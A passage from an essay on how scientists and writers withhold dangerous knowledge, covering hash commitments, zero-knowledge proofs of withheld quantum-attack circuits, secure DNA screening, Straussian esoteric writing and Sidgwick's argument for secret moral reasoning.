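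A deletion on LessWrong had a similar effect. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and for several years the forum banned discussion of the idea, which became widely known as "Roko's basilisk". Many people took the deletion as a sign that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later said he hadn't believed it and had objected to spreading an idea that might harm its readers. The false inference is what we would expect from unravelling in a forum that seldom deletes posts. Still, the case is weak evidence about dangerous facts, because few people think the argument is sound.

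Lewis and his co-authors trace al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to public American concern, a case that involved no suppression. Their account fits an April 1999 memo, later recovered from a computer in Kabul, in which the deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made. But this is one man's explanation to a colleague, and it doesn't establish that al-Qaeda would have overlooked these weapons if Western officials had said less. If anything, the memo supports speaking less in public, while *Spycatcher* is evidence against trying to stop other people from speaking.

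### The suppression nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often suppression backfires, because failures are much easier to notice than successes. Suppose people try to suppress 100 facts and succeed with 90. If historians hear about all ten failures but only nine of the 90 successes, suppression will seem to fail 53% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Some successful efforts at secrecy do become known later. Weart could describe the withheld measurement of carbon because physicists' papers and captured German reports later became available. In the Glomar case, Colby's arrangement with the editors held only until Anderson broke it, but Colby had some reason to think it might last. During the Second World War, the *Chicago Tribune* revealed that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code, and Japan did not act on the story, which suggests that even a published secret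 may do little damage if the enemy overlooks it.

The bans on *Spycatcher* and Morland's article also differ from a scientist's decision about her own unpublished work. In both cases, someone else already had the information and wanted to print it, so the government had to fight in open court. Turner and Szilard only had to ask a journal to wait. The fission papers are therefore a better guide for a scientist deciding whether to stay silent. Their absence from journals gave away that a project existed, but the measurements in them stayed out of print.

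## Proving a claim without revealing its content

The physicists who held back their fission papers in 1940 relied on Breit's committee to record who had found what, and when. Earlier scientists had protected their claim to a discovery without a committee, by publishing it as an anagram. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled Latin sentence about Saturn, which looked like three bodies through his telescope. When he later gave the solution, other astronomers could see that he had already made the observation when he sent the anagram.

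The English scientist Robert Hooke did the same with his law of springs. His anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, rearranges to *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", meaning that a spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard. *Quotations*, a page on the MacTutor history of mathematics website, dates the anagram to 1676, and Hooke announced the law in 1678. Hachette Learning's *Robert Hooke* explains that he wanted to claim the discovery and gain time to verify it without alerting anyone who might take the credit.

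Hooke's 14 letters have about 1.2 billion possible arrangements, but a rival who already suspected the law could confirm it by writing it in Latin and counting the letters. An anagram may also have more than one solution. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters of Galileo's anagram into a message about two moons of Mars. A dishonest author could therefore wait to see what turned out to be true before choosing a solution.

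### Hash commitments

A modern commitment replaces the anagram with a hash, a short code that a public mathematical procedure produces from a text of any length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. With a good procedure, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text or to find two texts with the same hash. A researcher who has found a software flaw could commit to her finding as follows:

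1. She writes the finding down.
2. She adds a long random string, which she keeps secret for now.
3. She computes the hash of the text and the string together, and publishes it somewhere that shows the date.
4. Once it is safe, she publishes the text and the string.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

A match shows that the text existed on that date and that she hasn't changed it since. It doesn't show that the text is true, because she could have committed to a mistake. She could also commit to two opposite predictions and reveal only the correct one. To rule this out, she can list her commitments in advance and promise to open them all.

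The random string matters most when there are few possible statements. Suppose she commits only to the name of the faulty product, which could be any of 1,000. Without the string, anyone could hash all 1,000 names in under a second and see which one matched. If she adds a random 128-bit string, each name has to be tried with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings. At a trillion attempts a second, testing a single name would take about 10¹⁹ years.

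### Hashes for unpatched flaws

Anthropic published commitments of this kind in April 2026, when it announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, listed 15 hashes of reports and demonstration attacks, each with a general description such as "lock screen bypass on smart phone". They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic's announcement the same day said the company would reveal the details once a fix was in place. The two promises conflict if a fix takes longer than 135 days.

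Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Until Anthropic publishes them, outsiders have to rely on other evidence. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic hired the contractors and reported the result. The hashes do prevent Anthropic from passing off a flaw found in June as one of the 15 it claimed in April, but they don't cover the thousands of flaws that aren't on the list.

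### Answers and hazards that stay hidden

Hashes can also let people check an answer without seeing a list of correct ones. Developers of tests for AI models usually publish the answers, which is risky when the questions concern biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing only hashes of the answers. A tester would hash the model's answer and check whether the result matched the published hash.

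Testers need everything that goes into the hash to check a model's answer, so including a secret random string would make checking impossible. Anyone who can check an answer can also check guesses, so a hashed answer is safe only if it is hard to guess. This rules out most one-word and multiple-choice answers. Bricman considered attackers who use ready-made tables of hashes, and problems that arise as AI models become more capable.

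DNA companies have a similar problem when they screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab point out that adding a new threat to a public list gives a blueprint to people who might misuse it. Hashing the list wouldn't hide it, because scientists have published the genomes of many viruses, and an attacker could hash every stretch of them and look for matches.

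A screening system called SecureDNA aims to keep both its list of hazards and customers' orders secret. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), who analysed its security, say it uses "distributed oblivious pseudorandom functions", which produce codes that depend on a secret key divided among several servers. The DNA company disguises each piece of an order mathematically before sending it to the servers. Each server applies its part of the key, and the company then removes the disguise, leaving a coded piece that the system can compare with a coded list of hazards. The servers don't learn what the customer ordered, and the company can't test guesses about the list without the servers' help.

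Someone could still learn about the list by placing many orders and noting which ones the company refuses, so the operators need to limit the number of queries. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge, because a customer whose harmless order matches an entry on the list can't look up that entry.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike a commitment, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. She wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is which. Ben shows Ana one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows her the balls again, and Ana says whether he swapped them.

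If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and she would have one chance in 1,048,576 of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which one is red.

Ben is convinced because he tossed the coin himself, but a stranger watching a recording might suspect that he and Ana had agreed on the answers beforehand. A proof meant for the public therefore needs test questions that nobody could have arranged. One solution is to compute the questions from a hash of whatever is being tested, so that any change to it also changes the questions.

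Software can now produce zero-knowledge proofs about the output of ordinary computer programs. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who knows the numbers can prove that the program output 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

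### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, researchers from Google and other institutions used this method to support a warning about cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break by working out an owner's private key from the public one. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that this would take 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. Another version needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

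Google's team had published its earlier attack designs in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the quantum computer, because criminals might use them before cryptocurrencies could change their cryptography. The researchers still wanted to publish the estimate, since people who think the danger is distant may delay that change. But they worried that publishing it without evidence might also do harm, because unfounded alarm can damage confidence in a currency.

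Their proof concerns one step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the computation. They ran a public program on the secret circuit. The program publishes a hash of the circuit as a commitment, generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit, checks the outputs, and counts the qubits and gates. The proof shows that the program ran to the end and that the circuit stayed within the stated limits. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most about one chance in 2¹³⁰ of passing. A smaller error rate doesn't matter much, because the attack would still usually work.

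Someone could still keep making trivial changes to a faulty circuit until the test questions happened to miss its errors. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants did this in a contest that used the same testing method. Hiding an error rate of 0.1% would take about 8,300 attempts on average, but hiding a rate of 1% would take more than 2¹²⁸.

Anyone can work out the cost of the whole attack from the proven step. The attack repeats point addition 28 times and uses another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates each time. For the version with fewer qubits, this gives

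28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the published limit of 90 million. The proof doesn't cover the paper's most striking claims, that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and could take as little as nine minutes. Those depend on assumptions about future hardware.

A contributor to the online discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* called the proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. But in April Trail of Bits forged a proof that Google's original checking software accepted. Mistakes in the software let Trail of Bits submit a circuit that no quantum computer could run and make the software report that the circuit used no Toffoli gates. Google corrected the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

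Readers don't have to trust the scientists, but the forgery shows that they still have to trust the software. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. The proof itself also relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer that could break them could forge it.

### Claims that no program can check

Google could use this method because an ordinary computer can test the circuit. Most dangerous findings in biology depend on experiments. When Arnon's team withheld the sequence of its botulinum toxin, it could have published a hash to prove later that it had the sequence in 2013. But a hash couldn't have proved that the available antitoxins failed, because government scientists needed mice and nerve cells to test that. Testing a claim like this still requires a laboratory that has restricted access to the material.

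### What a proof gives away

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that the claim is true, which can be an idea hazard. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their proof reveals two general features of their design, though both were common in earlier work. Other researchers also learned from their estimate how much improvement was possible.

By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had presented a complete design with similar resource requirements. Long and colleagues then reported more efficient circuits from their contest, which began in late May and attracted more than 100 participants working with AI systems. The table compares versions of point addition designed to use few qubits.

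| Source | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Withheld |
| Schrottenloher | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published |
| Long and colleagues | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Published |

Long and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't exact, because the circuits have different interfaces and the papers count costs differently.

Google's announcement may not have caused these results. Researchers had been reducing the resources needed for such attacks for years, and Schrottenloher took his main idea from earlier published work. But Google's figures gave him a target, which he set out to match, and its paper narrowed his search by making clear, as he notes, that the team had used the standard form of the attack instead of a newer compressed one.

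Withholding the circuits therefore kept comparable designs out of print for only about three months, and no quantum computer was large enough to run them during that time. The delay probably gave cryptocurrency owners little protection, although the published estimate may still have led some of them to prepare.

Outsiders also can't build on a method they haven't seen. The anagram about calculus that Newton sent to Leibniz in 1677, included in OrnaVerum's *Scientific Ciphers* (2024), supported Newton's claim to the method but taught Leibniz no mathematics. Similarly, entrants in the 2026 contest could adapt Schrottenloher's design because he had published it, but could use Google's figures only as a target. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual disclosure, because others need to see a method to build on it and defenders need technical details.

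## Esoteric writing as a filter on readers

An esoteric writer tries to teach a few readers through a hidden meaning that the rest overlook, whereas a commitment or a zero-knowledge proof hides the method behind a claim from every reader. Esoteric writing could help with idea hazards, which redaction does little to contain, but it works only if most of the people who find the hidden meaning should have it.

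### Strauss's thesis

Leo Strauss, a political philosopher and German émigré to the United States, began the modern debate about esoteric writing with his 1941 essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing*, which became the title essay of a 1952 book. Strauss argued that many of the great philosophers had lived under some kind of persecution, from the Inquisition to social ostracism. He thought that some had responded by putting their real views on the most important questions only "between the lines".

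He imagined a historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the government's account of the history of religion. Nobody would stop the historian from publishing an attack on the liberal view, so he writes one. He has to describe that view first, and does so in a dull style full of technical terms and quotations. Then, for three or four sentences, he states the liberal case more forcefully than liberals ever did. The rest of the book repeats and expands the ruling party's most violent slogans. A thoughtful young reader notices the lively passage, returns to it, and finds that the slogans now bore him.

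According to Strauss, this can work because thoughtless people read carelessly and miss what a careful reader finds. A censor may read carefully too, but if the state follows legal procedure, he has to prove the author hid something on purpose. The author can always say a strange sentence was a slip.

Strauss thought that philosophers' reasons for concealment changed around the middle of the seventeenth century. In his account, earlier philosophers regarded the truth itself as a lasting danger to the public. They believed that most people would never be able to accept philosophy, and would have concealed it even if no government had threatened them. Later philosophers did not share this view. They hid their views just enough to avoid punishment, because they wanted to educate the public and end persecution.

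### Four reasons to hide a meaning

Arthur Melzer's *Philosophy Between the Lines* (2014), the fullest defence of Strauss's thesis, distinguishes four motives for esoteric writing:

- Defensive: the author hides opinions that could get him punished. Athens had executed Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young, so the danger was real.
- Protective: the author hides truths that he thinks would harm society.
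- Pedagogical: the author sets puzzles so that readers have to think for themselves. *The Educational Benefits of Obscurity*, a reprinted chapter of Melzer's book, lists riddles and contradictions among the methods.
- Political: the author wants to change society and hides how far the change would go. City Journal's *Everyone's an Esoteric* describes how Enlightenment thinkers used esoteric writing as a tactic against monarchy and the Church.

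Only the protective motive concerns truths that would hurt other people. Damon Linker's *What if Leo Strauss was right?*, in The Week, explains it through Melzer's contrast between open and closed societies. Most societies in history have been closed, meaning they rested on unquestioned customs and stories about their divine origin. Philosophers asked whether the customs were good and the stories true. Anyone who publicly answered "no" could weaken the beliefs that held the society together, even if he was right.

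In a passage that Strauss quotes, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert attributed this motive to his contemporary Montesquieu. D'Alembert wrote that Montesquieu had veiled some important truths from people they would harm, while keeping those truths accessible to the wise.

An author may also have several motives at once. Strauss linked protecting readers with defending the author, since he thought that people hurt by an unpleasant truth would want to hurt whoever told it. An author who fears punishment can therefore easily persuade himself that he is keeping quiet for other people's sake.

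### How Maimonides hid his meaning

Historians usually have to infer an esoteric writer's methods from his books, but the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides described his own. He wrote *Guide for the Perplexed* for religious readers who had studied philosophy and were troubled by passages of Scripture whose literal meaning conflicted with reason. He wanted to show them that many of these passages were figurative.

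Jewish law limited what Maimonides could say about the biblical account of the Creation, which he identified with natural science, and Ezekiel's vision of a divine chariot, which he identified with metaphysics. The rabbis had ruled that a teacher could explain the Creation to only one person at a time. He could not fully explain the chariot to anyone, and could give the main headings only to a student who was wise and able to reason for himself. Maimonides recognized that explaining these subjects in a book would be like explaining them to thousands of people.

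He therefore gave only the headings and scattered them among other topics so that the truths would be "at one time apparent, and at another time concealed". A reader who wants the whole argument has to find the pieces and put them together.

Maimonides also left things out where readers would expect them. In some chapters, he only alluded to one meaning of an ambiguous word because he did not wish to state it there. A reader who notices the gap has to look for the explanation in another chapter.

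Maimonides's best-known method was deliberate contradiction. He listed seven reasons why books contradict themselves, including changes of mind, unattributed quotations and carelessness, and claimed that any contradiction in his own book had one of two causes. The first is pedagogical, because a teacher sometimes has to give beginners a simple but inaccurate version of an idea and correct it later. The second is protective, because an author discussing metaphysics sometimes has to assume one answer in one place and the opposite answer in another, and must keep uneducated readers from noticing. Maimonides didn't mark which contradictions were which.

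Not every oddity in the text has a hidden meaning. In the Book of Proverbs, a married woman seduces a young man while her husband is away. Maimonides read the story as a warning against bodily pleasure, but told readers not to look for meaning in her bed coverings or her husband's journey, which only completed the story. He complained that many people found secrets in sentences that were never meant to contain any.

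Maimonides also asked readers to connect the book's chapters with one another and attend to every word. He made them swear not to explain to others anything they had learned only from the book. He preferred to please one intelligent man and displease ten thousand fools when he could find no other way to teach an established truth.

These statements make the *Guide* less secretive than most hidden writing. Anyone who reads the introduction learns that the author is concealing something, which is close to declared withholding. But Maimonides didn't say where the hidden material was. He planned to explain Ezekiel's vision so that ordinary readers would think he had added nothing to the biblical text. They would know that the book had secrets but wouldn't recognize this explanation as one of them.

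### What the filter has to do

A simple calculation shows when esoteric writing is better than publishing openly or staying silent. Let B be the benefit if every well-meaning reader understands a dangerous idea, and H the harm if every ill-meaning reader does. Suppose a share g of the well-meaning readers and a share b of the ill-meaning ones decode the text. If benefit and harm rise in proportion to these shares, then

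value of esoteric writing = g × B − b × H.

Open publication has a value of B − H, and silence has a value of 0. The table uses a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, so that open publication does slightly more harm than good.

| Who understands the idea | Well-meaning readers | Ill-meaning readers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (open publication) | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| Nobody (silence) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
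| Clever readers, whatever their intentions | 30% | 30% | −0.6 |
| Mostly well-meaning readers | 30% | 10% | +1.8 |
| Mostly ill-meaning readers | 10% | 30% | −2.6 |

If decoding depends only on cleverness, and cleverness is equally common in both groups, then g equals b. Hiding the idea reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so the value is g × (B − H). This always lies between the value of silence and the value of open publication, so an author would do at least as well by choosing the better of those two.

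To beat both plain options, the text has to satisfy

(1 − g) ÷ (1 − b) < H ÷ B < g ÷ b.

If 30% of well-meaning readers and 10% of ill-meaning readers decode the text, esoteric writing is best when the harm is between about 0.78 and 3 times the benefit. Below that range the author should publish openly, and above it she should say nothing. If the same share of each group decodes the text, both ends of the range are 1, so esoteric writing is never the best choice.

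The calculation overstates the value of esoteric writing when a single attacker could do all the damage. Suppose 20 ill-meaning readers each have an independent 10% chance of decoding the text. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the expected harm is about 10.5 instead of 1.2. If the benefit still depends on how many well-meaning readers understand, the value falls from +1.8 to about −7.5. That is much worse than open publication, because hiding the idea removes 70% of the benefit but only 12% of the harm.

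### Telling good readers from clever ones

Strauss himself raised the objection that a clever and careful reader might be untrustworthy and report the author to the authorities. He answered that esoteric writing would be impossible if Socrates had been "entirely wrong" to say that virtue is knowledge. His argument works only if thoughtful people are trustworthy, at least most of the time, but he offered no evidence that they are.

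Modern cases give little reason to rely on this. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader who started an anthrax programme after studying scientific publications, was a trained surgeon. Readers who mean harm may also try harder. A vaccine developer has many other papers to read and may never suspect that an odd paragraph matters, while someone looking for a weapon has a strong reason to study it. A filter based on effort would also stop working if a language model could compare the passages for the reader, since anyone could then ask it for a book's hidden meaning.

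Maimonides had a better reason than a biologist would to sort readers by education. He worried that readers' own faith might suffer, whereas a biologist worries about what a reader might do to others. An uneducated believer, he thought, could read the biblical stories literally without noticing any problem, but an educated one had already noticed the conflict with reason and needed help. If the people who can decode a book are also the people who can cope with it, esoteric writing may well reach suitable readers more often than unsuitable ones. Education is a much poorer guide to who would misuse the genetic sequence of a virus.

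Writing for specialists can help keep dangerous information from malicious readers if few of them have the same training. A paper that only specialists can follow excludes most would-be terrorists, but it also excludes well-meaning people from other fields, and a hostile government's scientists can still understand it. An author usually can't find out how many malicious readers have the training.

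Personal vetting separates the two groups more directly. A teacher who has known a student for years can judge her character as well as her intelligence, and can stop teaching her if he becomes suspicious. The rabbis' rule about the chariot relied on this kind of judgment. It also required teaching by word of mouth, so there was no book for a stranger to find.

But oral teaching reaches few people, and the knowledge can easily die with them. Even if a chain of teachers and students has a 90% chance of surviving each generation, it has only a 12% chance of surviving 20. Maimonides wrote that the old explanation of the chariot had "entirely disappeared" from the Jewish people because nobody had written it down. He had worked out his own explanation from Scripture and philosophy, and admitted that it might be wrong. He decided to write it down because it would otherwise die with him, and he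 thought it would be wrong to withhold it from people who needed it.

If an author relies mainly on personal vetting to filter readers, she has little need for a hidden meaning. She can write the dangerous idea plainly and give it only to people she or an independent committee has approved. Those readers will understand more of it than they would from scattered hints, so g rises without b increasing.

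### Readers who explain what they find

Once any reader who decodes a text publishes an explanation, ill-meaning readers can learn its hidden meaning without decoding it themselves. Suppose 50 readers decode a text, and each independently has a 2% chance of publishing an explanation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the favourable case from the table, where the text is worth +1.8 if nobody explains it and −2 once someone does, this risk lowers its expected value to about −0.6.

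Maimonides tried to prevent this by making his readers swear an oath, but he couldn't enforce it. Scholars now have a professional reason to publish what they find in old books. According to Linker, Melzer urges them to reread the whole Western philosophical tradition for hidden meanings, at least up to the end of the eighteenth century. Publishing a secret probably does little damage if it is an old doubt about religion that people can now discuss freely, but a dangerous technical idea might remain dangerous for as long as the text survives.

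Sharing an idea privately in plain language carries a similar risk. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a public debate about free will would damage most people's piety. In a passage Strauss quotes, Hobbes told the Marquess of Newcastle that he was writing about the subject only because Bishop Bramhall had asked for an answer, and that he hoped both men would keep it private. His answer nevertheless appeared in print in 1654.

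### Whether the meaning is there at all

A good filter must also let the intended readers through, which requires them to recognize that the text has a hidden meaning and agree on what it is. Historians who have studied these books for years often can't do this. Strauss pointed out that scholars until the middle of the nineteenth century thought the Muslim philosopher Averroes was hostile to all religion, while scholars of Strauss's own time considered him a loyal Muslim. Scholars also disagreed about whether Montesquieu had a concealed plan for *The Spirit of the Laws* or had organized it badly.

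Strauss proposed rules to constrain interpretation. A reader should start from what the author openly says, understand the whole book, and never read between the lines where doing so would be less exact. The method applies only to authors who lived when law or custom enforced an orthodoxy. If a clear-headed author who knows the orthodox view well contradicts one of its essential points in passing, a reader can reasonably suspect that he rejects the whole of it. Strauss accepted that scholars who followed these rules would still disagree, but he argued that ordinary methods hadn't produced agreement either.

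The historian Quentin Skinner objected in 1969 that this method is almost immune to criticism. Anyone who doesn't see the hidden message counts as a careless reader, so failing to find it is never evidence that it isn't there. Skinner argued that historians should ask what an author could have intended to communicate to the readers of his time. The requirement of persecution doesn't rule out much, because Strauss counted social ostracism as persecution, and almost every society ostracizes people for some opinions.

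The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar objection in *Leo Strauss and Mother Night* (2024), on the blog Crooked Timber. He argued that if philosophers may mean the opposite of what they say, and only initiates can tell when they do, those initiates can make the history of philosophy mean whatever they want.

Melzer replies that the writers themselves said they wrote this way. In *A Chronological Compilation of Testimonial Evidence for Esotericism*, an online appendix to his book, he presents all the major explicit statements he had found, from Homer to Wittgenstein. Linker estimates that the collection runs to about 100 pages. These statements are stronger evidence than an odd sentence in a philosopher's book because historians don't have to decode them. A reviewer of *Philosophy Between the Lines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the question of whether such a tradition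 existed "case closed", but thinks Melzer may exaggerate how far people later forgot it.

The testimony is good evidence against the charge that Strauss invented the practice, but it doesn't resolve Skinner's objection to particular interpretations. Maimonides admitted that he hid things, but his readers can still be wrong about what he hid. A philosopher may also have concealed his religious doubts and stated the rest of his philosophy plainly. An author's statement that he wrote esoterically doesn't show that he meant to protect others, since he may only have wanted to stay out of prison.

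Melzer's evidence also creates a problem for using esoteric writing as a filter. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Philosophy Between The Lines* highlights Melzer's puzzle that older thinkers spoke openly about the practice, while modern ones mostly forgot it had existed. If educated readers knew that philosophers hid things in their books, those with bad intentions knew to look there. That knowledge would have been less revealing if almost every philosophical book was thought to have a secret, just as a non-committal answer reveals little when an institution gives it to every question. A modern scientist who planted a contradiction in an otherwise ordinary paper wouldn't have that protection once someone noticed the contradiction.

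### The harm done by the surface text

The calculation so far counts only the effects of the hidden meaning, but most people read the surface meaning. If the surface meaning does harm S, the value of the text becomes g × B − b × H − S. In the favourable case from the table, any surface harm above 1.8 would make publishing the text worse than publishing nothing.

In Strauss's example of an imaginary historian, a few thoughtful young people find the liberal argument in the historian's book. Everyone else reads an attack on liberalism by a respected scholar, supported by quotations from the party's own writings. Strauss described how the party's slogans affect the reader who sees through them, but not how they affect the others.

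Farrell worried more about what esoteric writing does to the writer. An author whose two audiences want opposite things can say what pleases one and drop hints for the other. She then never has to choose between them, and can believe that her real loyalty is to whichever side she prefers. Farrell's example is Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Mother Night*, whose American hero, Howard Campbell Jr., makes Nazi propaganda that contains coded messages for the other side. His audience hears the propaganda whatever he intends, and nobody, including Campbell, can tell whether he is a secret opponent of the Nazis or a sincere Nazi who sends the messages as insurance.

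Farrell put the problem in terms of game theory. Listeners can tell Nazis from their opponents only if the two behave differently, and someone who openly supports one side while hinting at support for the other removes that difference. Readers may then doubt the author's plain statements too, including any denial that she writes esoterically. Scientists rely on one another's published claims, so this doubt would do serious harm in science. A paper whose surface meaning was false would mislead every colleague who missed the hidden one, whereas a redacted paper would only withhold some details.

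A surface text can be true. Maimonides compared a good parable to a golden apple in a silver filigree case, because its literal meaning is valuable and its hidden meaning is more valuable. A scientist could write a sound paper on a harmless subject and hide something else in it. But she would have to write two good papers in one, and her colleagues still wouldn't know that she was withholding anything.

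### Coded discussion on forums

Members of LessWrong have considered how to discuss sensitive ideas without telling everyone, but their proposals rarely involve hidden meanings. In June 2020 the psychiatrist who blogged as Scott Alexander deleted his blog, *Slate Star Codex*, because *The New York Times* planned to publish his real name. The same day Donald Hobson suggested a communication system to avoid censorship, in a post that GreaterWrong lists under information hazards.

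Hobson wanted members to post anonymously, with nothing linking posts by the same author. The system would delay each post by a random time of up to a week to hide the author's time zone. Only members with enough "karma", points that other members award for good contributions, could read the posts. They might see only four a day, to make it harder to copy the whole collection. The posts themselves would be in plain language.

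He mainly wanted to protect authors from online mobs, a defensive motive in Melzer's sense. Karma at least reflects behavior as well as cleverness, although a patient attacker could earn it. One commenter preferred to have a trusted person choose readers who had shown good judgment. Others suggested a quiz on basic mathematics and the forum's best-known essays, which would select for shared training. But a single approved reader could defeat any of these methods by publishing screenshots. Commenters also warned that authors' writing styles could identify them, and that a secret forum would look suspicious and attract the press.

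Another LessWrong post, *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, suggested letting authors restrict a post to logged-in members or to those with a certain amount of karma. It also proposed an email address where outsiders could send a closed group ideas for making AI more capable. A panel would forward the significant ideas to the group, and could demand a working demonstration to discourage cranks. Outsiders could then contribute without learning what the group's members knew.

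Pearson came closer to esoteric writing in *Will Pearson's Shortform*, where he asked whether people who couldn't safely reveal themselves might build trust by broadcasting plausibly deniable messages and replying in the same way. Nobody would know who was listening, or how many people were. Someone replied that people trust one another because they expect to benefit from cooperating again, and that anonymity makes this difficult and vetting impossible.

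In October 2024 another member asked how to find others who had come across the same potential infohazard without revealing it to the public. A published hash could partly do this if the author left out the secret random string. Anyone who already had the exact text, or guessed it, could then recognize the hash. But two people who discover an idea separately will hardly ever describe it in the same words, so their hashes wouldn't match.

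## Whether it can be right to hide reasons from the public

Authors who hid a meaning to protect their readers, a motive Melzer calls protective, assumed they could rightly decide which truths other people should know. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates goes further and proposes teaching citizens a false story, which translators usually call the "noble lie". In the story, citizens were born from the earth as members of a gold, silver or bronze class, and a just life means doing what suits their nature.

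In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; Polish version *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013), the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer cite the story as an early case of hiding moral views from the public. They write that only the philosopher-rulers know it is a myth, but Plato's Socrates says he would ideally like the rulers to believe it too.

Socrates wants the class system because he thinks it will make the city work well, but the noble lie hides this reason from citizens and gives them a false one. If the rulers refused to explain the system, citizens could keep asking why it exists, whereas citizens who believe the lie think they already know.

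### Acts that are right only in secret

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known modern argument for hiding moral reasons. As a utilitarian, he thought an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness, on balance, as anything else the person could do. He took his own public statements seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he resigned his fellowship in 1869 because it required him to subscribe to Church of England doctrines he could no longer accept in good conscience.

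Sidgwick began with a lie that anyone could defend openly, a voter's false answer to someone who asks how he voted in a secret ballot. Lies usually do harm by misleading the listener and weakening trust. Here it is better for the questioner to be misled, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so a utilitarian would want everyone to know and follow the rule.

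Other acts do good only while few people do them. An army might break a bridge that a single traveller can cross safely. A lie may do some good in a society where most people are honest, although general lying would be a disaster. Sidgwick contrasted lying with celibacy. Humanity would die out if everyone stayed celibate, but people can openly approve of one person's celibacy because most others will want to marry anyway. Honesty depends much more on moral disapproval of lying. If everyone agreed that people may lie when they like, that disapproval would fade and many more people would lie.

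His argument has six steps:

1. An act is right if no alternative would have better results.
2. Its results include what other people do when they hear about it.
3. Some acts do more good than harm if they stay secret, but more harm than good if people find out.
4. Those acts are right only in secret.
5. If most people believed that secrecy could make an act right, they would hide more of their wrongdoing, and public disapproval could no longer discourage it.
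6. Utilitarians should therefore hide this belief as well. In Sidgwick's words, "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

Sidgwick called these conclusions paradoxical. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident enough to break a useful rule on the ground that few others would do the same. The paradox would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because nobody could expect the others to follow different principles.

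Confidence in secrecy matters because a small error in estimating the chance of discovery can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. Suppose a secret act would do 10 units of good, and its discovery would do 100 units of harm. The act is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% expects a net gain of 5 units, but if the true chance is 15%, the expected result is a loss of 5. The person estimating this chance is usually the one who wants to act, and so has a motive to guess low.

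### Four cases

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick with a case for each type of secrecy he described:

- Asking people to give 10% of their income to the poor may raise more than asking them to give everything they can spare. The higher standard is still correct, and someone who would live up to it should hear about it privately.
- An officer teaches a carefully chosen few how to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
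- A general secretly spares a deserter who has two small children. If other soldiers knew, more of them might desert.
- A surgeon could kill one patient undetectably and use his organs to save four others.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon would act rightly if secrecy were perfect and the killing never led to another. Real surgeons can't know this, so they think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a killing. Their case about the interrogators also depends on whether anyone could be trained to use such methods only when they are justified, which they leave open.

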